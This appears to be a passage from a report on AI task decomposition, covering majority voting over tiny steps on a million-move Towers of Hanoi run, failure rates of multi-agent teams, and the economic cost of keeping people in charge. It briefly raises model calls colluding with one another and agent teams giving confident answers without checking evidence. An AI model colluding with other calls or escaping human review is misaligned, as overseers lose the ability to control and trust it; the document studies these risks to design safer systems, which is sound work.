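*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an AI system can get when each call to a model does very little work. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

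Each model call made one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned its move and the new position. The system repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded badly formatted answers and very long ones, because both tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

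If each answer is correct with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, the chance that voting picks the correct move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the lead required. With p at 99.9%, a system that asked only once per move would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves. A required lead of two votes would give it a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of three would give it 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks are not much more expensive per step than short ones.

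The system solved the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Asking for more moves at a time would have cost far more, because an answer counts as a correct vote only if every move in it is right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if a model got 1% of moves wrong, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one.

This is strong evidence that a system can complete a very long task even if none of its parts looks more than one step ahead. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and the position of the disks contained all the information the next call needed. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which means working out a plan, from execution, and they tested only execution. A short ordinary program could also solve the puzzle.

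Voting also works only if the model's mistakes are mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. On the hospital project, several copies of a model might all misread a ward drawing in the same way, and the mistake would then win the vote.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps are safer as well as more reliable, because each model call gets little information, can do little, and has few chances to collude with other calls. This seems right for the individual calls, but whoever writes the strategy still decides what the million steps accomplish together.

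### Teams of agents

Teams of agents with broader jobs have done much worse. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined seven open-source systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The paper attributes 44.2% of the failures to system design, 32.3% to breakdowns between agents and 23.5% to poor checking. Most of the models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so today's failure rates may be much lower.

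The types of failure may have lasted longer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses 3,211 failed runs and attributes the failures less to initial mistakes than to the teams' inability to repair errors, check results and reach agreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence, and the team gave a confident answer anyway. In another case, agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared.

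The best controlled comparison of single agents and teams of agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested both with the same tools, prompts and computing budget, in 260 configurations on six benchmarks.

| Task | Change in performance compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinating agent | +80.8% |
| Web browsing, with agents exchanging messages freely | +9.2% |
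| Planning in a game, with any kind of team | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so if a single agent passed half of the planning tasks, a 70% drop would leave the team passing 15%. Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can work on at the same time, but in the planning game each step has to be consistent with the earlier ones. The agents in that game also used much of their shared budget exchanging information. Teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a central checker.

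Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough tendency, since their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. If it holds, companies will have less reason to use teams of agents as individual agents improve.

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life explanation for METR's curves, made a related comparison in 2026. Imas and colleagues cite it and another paper for the claim that adding agents gives roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer, but they don't describe the tasks or budgets. They also cite an interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for a long time. This evidence favours longer tasks for individual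 agents, but not necessarily longer goal spans.

### Which work splits cleanly

Work splits well when people know the steps in advance, can check each result, and can write down everything the next worker needs. On the hospital project, such work includes matching invoices to deliveries, testing sections of pipe, and checking drawings against building regulations. Different workers could also price ten parts of the building separately, much like the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' tests.

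Designing a ward is harder to split, because moving the medicine store changes the route to every bed. One worker probably needs to keep the whole layout in mind, though perhaps for only two weeks. Settling a dispute between electricians and ceiling fitters is even harder to split, because much of the relevant information is in their heads and can change when someone asks about it.

Re-planning the whole project is the clearest case of work that is hard to split, because nobody knows the steps. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided, or can be divided only at a prohibitive cost. Their early attempt to have AI work out how to split a problem gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, which is far simpler than a construction project. Choosing how to divide a project is much of the director's job. Splitting the other work leaves the open-ended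 planning in one place, where a person could do it or closely supervise an AI that does.

### What the designs would cost

For work that splits cleanly, the extra cost seems small. Voting takes at least three answers per step, but these can come from cheap models running at the same time. Where splitting damages quality, as in the planning game, a company could give the whole job to one agent whose goal ends when the job is done.

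It is unknown how much capability, if any, developers would lose by using Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that the same training would make the Predictor both more accurate and safer, which would be a great advantage if it worked. But the method gives up training on real-world results, and developers now rely heavily on rewarding success to make agents better at long tasks.

Keeping people in charge takes their time. Suppose AI prepares the options so well that a director needs only a fifth of the time per project and can run five projects at once. In the invented economy from the weak-link example, where AI does 85% of the work and people do the physical tasks, output would be 9.1 times today's level, compared with 10 times if AI did all the planning. If machines also did the physical work, human planning would cap output at 100 times today's level, while full automation would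 have no cap. On these numbers, keeping people in charge would reduce output by about 9% at first and by far more in a much richer economy.

But an individual firm may not accept even a 9% loss if its rivals avoid it. Gwern Branwen expects buyers to prefer agents to advisers, and in Ide and Talamàs's model, autonomous AI produces more output. Drexler replies that senior decision makers will want to keep their authority, since each further decision they hand over brings more risk and less benefit. He is probably right about hospital boards, which make big decisions slowly and answer for accidents. But in online advertising and financial trading, a rival can respond within seconds and a bad decision often costs only money, so firms there will probably give up human review first. Some of them may also want systems that pursue profit for years.

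Firms would be more willing to accept a rule requiring human approval for major decisions if it also bound their competitors. The rule would not help them against rivals in countries without it, and regulators would have to check that the people approving decisions had actually considered them.
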